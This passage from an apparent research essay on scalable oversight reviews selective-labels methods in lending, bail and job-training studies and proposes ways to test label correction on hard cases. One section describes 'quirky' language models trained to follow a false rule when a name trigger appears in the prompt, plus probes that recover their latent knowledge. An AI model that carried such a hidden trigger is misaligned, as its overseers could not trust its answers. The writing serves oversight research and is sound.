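Trimming made the estimates more stable, but it also changed which people they covered. In the CPS comparison, it removed 21 of the 185 trainees and raised the benchmark from $1,794 to $1,911. In the PSID comparison, the benchmark fell to $306. Such a change may be acceptable when a few unusual people drop out. But in the example of the 10,000 cases, keeping only cases with trusted counterparts could mean dropping all 3,000 hard ones, which the correction is meant to fix.

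### Lending to people the bank would have turned away

A credit scoring model predicts whether an applicant will repay. The lender trains it on past borrowers, because rejected applicants have no repayment record. Reject inference tries to make up for this by estimating whether the rejected applicants would have repaid and using the estimates in training.

Banasik, Crook and Thomas had unusual data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone. They could therefore treat applicants who scored below the cutoff in the lender's old model as rejected, and hide their known outcomes. In *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (2003), they compared a model trained only on the accepted applicants with one trained on all of them. The second model, which corresponds to the gold ceiling, classified applicants only slightly better.

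This is the most encouraging result in the three fields, but it isn't a success for reject inference, because the ordinary model had extrapolated well without correction and left little to improve. Because the gap was so small, any recovery ratio would also be very unstable. The result applies to the lender's own cutoffs, and a much stricter cutoff might have left a larger gap.

*Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) summarises tests of two corrections. The 2003 study also tested the bivariate probit, which models acceptance and repayment together and allows unrecorded traits to affect both, much like the selection model in LaLonde's study. The probit achieved only a small part of a possible gain that was already modest. In later experiments on the same sample, predictions got worse with augmentation, which reweights accepted applicants so that together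 they resemble everyone who applied.

Augmentation is a form of importance weighting and has the same weakness. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) says it assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same file are equally likely to default. If a loan officer turned someone down for a good reason that isn't in the file, augmentation will treat that person as no riskier than accepted applicants with the same file. The paper's review of earlier studies found no significant improvement from augmentation in any of them. Like other importance weighting, augmentation also can't help with scores at which the lender accepts nobody.

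Few researchers have data from a lender that accepts nearly everyone. A common substitute, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) mentions, is to move the acceptance threshold. If a lender accepted everyone who scored above 600, the researcher pretends the threshold was 650 and hides the outcomes of borrowers who scored between 600 and 650. This is the closest design in these fields to hiding labels by difficulty, and it has a similar flaw. The lender accepted all the simulated rejects, so a method that works on them may still fail on applicants who scored 500.

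The same paper compared models' performance on accepted applicants with their performance on an unbiased sample, and found that performance on accepted applicants was a poor criterion for choosing a model. For lenders without an unbiased sample, it proposes a measure called kickout, which is based on how reject inference changes the set of applicants a model would accept. Replacing a known defaulter with a rejected applicant can't increase the number of bad loans, while replacing a borrower who repaid can't reduce it. Methods therefore score better when they replace known defaulters, but the score can't show whether the new applicants would have repaid.

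In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and colleagues (2024) used better data from a lender of small loans that had approved some applicants at random. Their method adds inferred labels for only a selection of the rejected applicants. They concluded that reject inference is difficult and has modest potential, which supports the earlier finding with another lender's data and a newer method.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with evaluation. Lenders usually judge a model on accepted applicants, which is a misleading guide to how it will do on all applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues instead estimated its performance on all applicants, using Bayesian statistics to combine the known outcomes with prior beliefs about the rejected ones. When they used this estimate to decide what share of applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%. At least in lending, a better estimate of where a model fails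 can thus be worth more than an attempt to repair its training data.

### Defendants whom judges release or detain

A court finds out whether a defendant returns only if the judge grants bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies how to evaluate a predictive model on such data. A model might appear to beat judges only because the judges had already detained the people the model would have misjudged.

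In court data, the judges' own decisions hide the outcomes, rather than a researcher. But judges differ in leniency, so a lenient judge reveals outcomes that a strict one would have left unknown. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. The method works only if courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so that different judges see similar people.

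Suppose a lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 150 miss their court date. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 700, of whom 100 miss theirs. To compare the model with the strict judge, the researcher takes the 900 people the lenient judge released and has the model detain the 200 it rates riskiest. If 80 of those 200 missed court, then 70 of the remaining 700 did, so the model does better than the strict judge, who had 100 missed dates at the same release rate.

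The 100 people whom the most lenient judge detained stay detained throughout the calculation. If the model would have released some of them, contraction can't show what they would have done. It also can't evaluate any policy that releases more than 90% of defendants, because even the most lenient judge released no more than that.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that earlier studies used contraction to show that algorithms could reduce reoffending more than some judges. The paper calls the method a heuristic and describes its extension to immigration detention decisions. Applying the method to a new population doesn't in itself show that it works there, because outcomes for detained people are still missing.

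The paper's own approach treats judge assignment as an instrumental variable, something that changes whether we see the outcome but doesn't otherwise affect it. Researchers can then work out formally what the data can identify. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes more recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who improved on existing heuristics and demonstrated their methods in a criminal justice setting. D'Amour points out that the data still come from the decision system that researchers want to improve.

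Judges also know things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Two people with identical records may therefore differ in risk, and the judge may have detained the riskier one for that reason. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then only narrow the answer to a range, which is called partial identification. To get a single answer, it assumes that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and that everyone had a real chance of release.

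The range can be wide. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of them miss court. If the judge had released everyone, between 105 and 405 defendants could have missed court, or 10.5% to 40.5%. If we assume that the other 300 would have missed court at least as often as those released, but no more than twice as often, the range narrows to between 15% and 19.5%. It narrows only because of that assumption, which the data can't confirm.

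Researchers can at least state such assumptions and vary them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) computes ranges for measures such as the true positive rate and the average squared error. In data from an Australian lender, different assumptions about unrecorded influences substantially changed the predicted credit risks. For label correction, researchers could similarly report results for several possible error rates on hard cases instead of assuming the 5% rate from the easy ones.

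*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the law may make certain offenders ineligible for bail, so even the most lenient judge's decisions can't show how they would behave if released. The paper proposes filling in labels where experts consistently make the same decision, on the theory that they often agree because they know the answer. A model trained on these labels can learn what experts already know, but it will also learn any mistake they all make. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that every method for filling in the missing labels depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

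### What carries over to hard cases

The job-training studies give the best support for hiding answers. Comparison with the control group revealed errors of thousands of dollars, including one that the available checks had missed. The studies also show that one success proves little, since changing the sample or the survey was enough to undo it, which is a good reason to test a correction on data from other sources too.

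The evidence about overlap is mixed. In the job-training data, overlap made different methods agree, but the shared answer could still be wrong. In lending, a model extrapolated well to applicants below the cutoff without overlap. Hiding every gold label above a cut point removes overlap on the difficulty score, and these studies don't establish how much harm that does in general. They do show that it helps to obtain outcomes in the missing region, such as those from the randomly approved loans.

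None of these studies tested label correction itself. A rejected applicant has no outcome, whereas a hard case has a weak label, which may be informative or misleading. Lenders also reject people because they expect them to default, not because their cases are hard to predict, and some of those cases may be very easy. Filling in labels where experts agree is of little use for cases that are hard because experts disagree.

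The most important difference from superhuman tasks is that these outcomes could in principle be observed. A lender can approve some risky applicants and wait to see whether they repay. A court could release more defendants, though a mistake may do too much harm. Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the program, but a randomised control group shows what similar people earned. Researchers can therefore check their methods again on the population they care about. On a superhuman task, nobody can reliably judge the answers, so selecting cases at random would not by itself produce any gold labels.

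## Test designs closer to tasks no one can label

The basic test hides one block of hard cases, opens it once and scores the result. The five changes below can make it more like a superhuman task. None removes the difference completely, but their weaknesses differ, so it makes sense to combine them.

### Forecasting the next band

Someone with a superhuman task needs to know how well a correction will work on cases harder than any it was scored on. Researchers can practise predicting this on tasks with known answers. They divide the hidden set into bands by difficulty score and reveal the answers one band at a time, from easiest to hardest. Before revealing each band's answers, they write down how accurate they expect its corrected labels to be.

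The hidden set in the running example has three bands of 1,000 cases. Suppose a trial inside the trusted set found the correction 97% accurate on one band of easy cases and 95% accurate on the next. The forecaster's simple rule is that accuracy will drop by as much as it did last time.

| Band | Forecast | Actual | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut point | 93% | 85% | 8 points |
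| Middle | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
| Hardest | 51% | 47% | 4 points |

Chance could explain the last miss, but probably not the first two. The rule overestimates accuracy because accuracy falls faster and faster. A single score for the whole hidden set would not have shown this.

The correction must stay frozen, and only the forecaster may see the opened bands. If the researchers retrained the correction on each band they opened, it would only ever have to extrapolate one step, and Kordi and colleagues found that training transfers best between neighbouring levels of difficulty. Real users may have to extrapolate much further, so the researchers should also forecast every band before opening any. From the trusted set alone, the same rule would have predicted 89% for the hardest band, which is 42 points too high.

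OpenAI registered forecasts of this kind for GPT-4's success on coding problems, grouped by difficulty (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023, *GPT-4 Technical Report*). The main miss was on the easiest group, so forecasts don't always fail on the harder problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and it extrapolated from smaller models to a larger one rather than from easy problems to hard ones.

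Three bands provide only three forecasts, all from one dataset, so researchers need to repeat the exercise on others. But more datasets won't show whether the forecasts hold for cases no one can label, because even the hardest band contains only cases that someone solved. Accuracy might fall suddenly or recover beyond them. Applying the example's rule once more gives a forecast of 26% accuracy on cases harder than any in the dataset. Few people would believe that forecast for yes/no labels, since random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

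### Planting errors above the cut point

A researcher who uses a small model as the weak labeller doesn't choose which errors it makes. To test whether a correction can handle a new kind of error, the researcher can plant one by leaving the weak labels on easy cases unchanged and applying a false rule to the hard ones. For example, the rule might label a hard X-ray "no fracture" whenever the break is close to a joint. The trusted set contains no examples of the errors this rule produces.

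Errors sometimes concentrate on hard cases. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audited 2,001 programming tasks graded by automatic tests and judged that the tests for 55% of them would reject correct solutions. In the original set of tasks, this flaw affected 74% of the tasks a model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Part of the difference arises because a faulty test makes a task look harder than it is. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the task description, the model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts.

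The planted test needs a control with the same number of errors, placed at random among the hard cases. If the correction repairs the random errors but not the planted ones, the pattern of the planted errors is causing the failure. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found a similar difference in small models trained from scratch on both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model assigned it 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models assigned it between 43.5% and 48.8%, showing no preference for the truth.

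It also matters whether a model can learn where the false rule applies. When Krestnikov's larger models could learn this, the correct solution's share fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it. A planted test should therefore have two versions, with and without a visible feature, such as case length, that shows which cases are hard and so lets the strong model learn where the errors begin.

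The closest existing experiment is by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a false rule when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the false rule counted a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

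The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between following Bob's rule and giving the right answers. Excluding two datasets with hardly any gap, recovery ranged from 40% to 92%. One kind of probe that learns without labels did worse with more data, recovering 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's. A correction that learns from the hard cases could have the same problem.

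These results are encouraging because they suggest that a model can still represent the right answer when it gives a false one. But the models had learned the right answers from gold labels in Alice's prompts, and nobody could provide such labels for a superhuman task. The models also switched to the false rule based on the name in the prompt rather than the difficulty of the question.

The stress tests of Canavan and colleagues suggest some good errors to plant, such as deference to a professor. A correction that fails on planted errors has a clear defect, but one that passes may still miss errors that nobody thought to plant.

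### Answers from records

Researchers can take an answer from a record even when nobody could have worked it out. In the author-gender task of Wen, Ankner and colleagues, for example, the bloggers had reported their own gender, so the researchers knew which of two posts a man wrote.

The five annotators were right on 60% of the 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for a model trained either on the recorded answers or with the label-free method. With 100 test pairs, the annotators' figure could be off by about 10 points either way, but it would still be well below the model's. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 77.0%. The annotators also labelled 48 pairs for use as training examples, and were right on only 53.8% of them. With these labels in the prompt, the model did not use its full ability.

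To turn this into a test of label correction, a researcher could have people label every pair, put the pairs they agree on in the trusted set, and hide the recorded answers to the rest. This would be a big improvement on the basic test because the weak labels would come from people and the hidden set could include cases that no annotator can solve.

However, such weak labels may contain very little information. By the earlier formula for a balanced yes/no question, a label that is right 53.8% of the time carries about 0.4% as much information as a gold label. The strong model would have to supply nearly all the answers, so the test would mostly measure how well a method elicits what the model already knows.

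The people who appear in records may also be unusual. For example, a later scan can settle whether an X-ray showed a fracture, but patients whose pain goes away seldom come back for one. Bloggers may misreport their gender, and the task of identifying it from their writing is superhuman only relative to five annotators. Someone who studies writing styles might do better.

### Answers that arrive later

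Some questions have no known answer today but will have one next year. A researcher can collect such questions, get weak labels for them, run the correction, publish the corrected labels with a date, and score them once the answers are known. Nobody can tune a method to answers that don't exist yet, and the strong model can't have memorised them.

To avoid waiting for new results, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ended. They point out that more of this research is available for weaker models with earlier cutoffs. However, a weaker model is a poorer stand-in for a superhuman one. A result may also have spread through drafts and talks before its official publication, so the researcher should check when it first became public.

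Many long-open questions in mathematics have been answered in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. A weak labeller who had marked every famous conjecture as true would have mislabelled this one.

Many of these results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, accompanied a large release of such results. A computer-checked proof gives a gold label that doesn't depend on whether reviewers can follow the argument. People must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

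However, the problems that get settled are a selected group. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe an AI agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences (about 9%). These are the problems an AI system could solve at an acceptable cost, so a strong model of a similar kind will probably do better on them than on the others. If a correction labelled all 353 Erdős problems and got seven of the nine resolved ones right, its accuracy on the whole list could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

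Selective reporting can make this worse. When OpenAI announced ten results in the summer of 2026, each costing less than $2,000, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Researchers can avoid selective reporting by fixing the list of questions in advance. *How much has discovery accelerated* (2026) counted solutions to problems on existing lists, such as those by David Hilbert and Stephen Smale, and found three problems that AI had helped solve that year. A fixed list shows how many problems remain open, but the solved ones may still not be typical.

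An organiser can also write new questions. For a challenge in February called First Proof, mathematicians chose ten research questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of them within a week. Ten questions are enough to show that a model can do research mathematics, but they are far too few to measure how accurate a correction is.

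### Options that experts can rule out

An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still know that one of the options is wrong. For instance, a heart specialist might be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such exclusions alone.

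Suppose each question has K options, one of them correct, and the expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, each with equal probability. A correction with accuracy A chooses a wrong option 1 − A of the time, and that option is the excluded one in 1/(K − 1) of those cases. The rate at which it picks the excluded option is therefore

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

which gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options, A = 1 − 3r. If the corrected labels match the excluded option on 80 of 1,000 hard questions, r is 8% and the estimated accuracy is 76%. This estimate doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of the questions. But on a yes/no question, ruling out one option reveals the right answer, so an exclusion is a gold label.

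Exclusions are less informative than gold labels when there are more than two options. The standard error of the estimate is

√((A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n),

or 2.6 points here, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 gold labels. Matching the precision of the gold labels would take 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, which is about 3,600. The problem grows with the number of options. On MMLU-Pro, where questions can have ten, Yin and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy from 300 exclusions in each of three runs. The average was 77.0%, close to the 78.0% measured with all the gold labels, but the runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

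The formula requires every wrong option to be equally likely to be excluded. To ensure this, Yin and colleagues propose that the researcher pick one option at random for each question and ask the specialist responsible for that option whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the question has a gold label, and if not, that option is excluded.

This works only if the specialists can always answer. On hard questions, they may rule out far-fetched options but not the tempting one that the correction chooses when it is wrong. Suppose they exclude the tempting option in only a tenth of those cases, instead of a third. Then r falls to 2.4%, and the formula estimates accuracy at 92.8% when it is really 76%. Specialists' mistakes lower the estimate. If 5% of their exclusions rule out the right answer, it falls from 76% to about 66%.

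Yin and colleagues generated their exclusions from known answers, so their experiments test the statistics but not whether real specialists can follow the procedure. They also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for ways to organise AI agents, and the systems it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. A correction method could also learn from exclusions, but the researcher would then need a separate set for scoring.

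### Bounds on overall accuracy

When no test design provides answers for some cases, one can still calculate the highest and lowest possible overall accuracy. Suppose 70% of cases are easy and their corrected labels are 98% accurate, while accuracy on the remaining 30%, the hard cases, is unknown. The easy cases contribute 0.7 × 98 = 68.6 percentage points. The hard cases contribute between 0 and 30 more, so overall accuracy is between 68.6% and 98.6%.

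Assumptions can narrow this range. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions above it and adds one. The exclusions come from the example above, and the forecast is invented.

| Assumption added | Accuracy on hard cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 68.6% to 98.6% |
| Labels are no more accurate on hard cases than on easy ones | 0% to 98% | 68.6% to 98.0% |
| Specialists never rule out the right answer | 0% to 92% | 68.6% to 96.2% |
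| Labels are at least as accurate as guessing | 25% to 92% | 76.1% to 96.2% |
| A forecast of 72% is off by at most 8 points | 64% to 80% | 87.8% to 92.6% |
| Exclusions are uniform over the wrong options | 76% | 91.4% |

The third row doesn't require uniform exclusions. If specialists are never wrong, every label that matches an excluded option is an error, so at least 8% of the labels on hard cases are wrong. The last row ignores sampling error, so it looks more exact than it is. With 1,000 exclusions, a 95% interval for overall accuracy would run from about 90% to 93%.

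Some of these assumptions are easy to doubt. Cases that are hard for people may be easy for models, so labels could be more accurate on the hard ones. Labels can also be worse than guessing when the errors follow a pattern. In the running example, the corrected yes/no labels in the hardest band were 47% accurate. The forecast narrows the range the most, from about 20 points to about 5, but it is also hard to defend because it requires assuming that accuracy doesn't change abruptly beyond the last band anyone could open.

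A user can also work backwards from the accuracy they need. For 95% accuracy overall, the labels on hard cases would have to be (95 − 68.6) / 30 = 88% accurate. A user who trusts the forecast, which puts that accuracy at 80% at most, should reject the correction. Without the forecast and the assumption of uniform exclusions, accuracy on the hard cases could be as high as 92%, so the user couldn't tell whether the correction was good enough.
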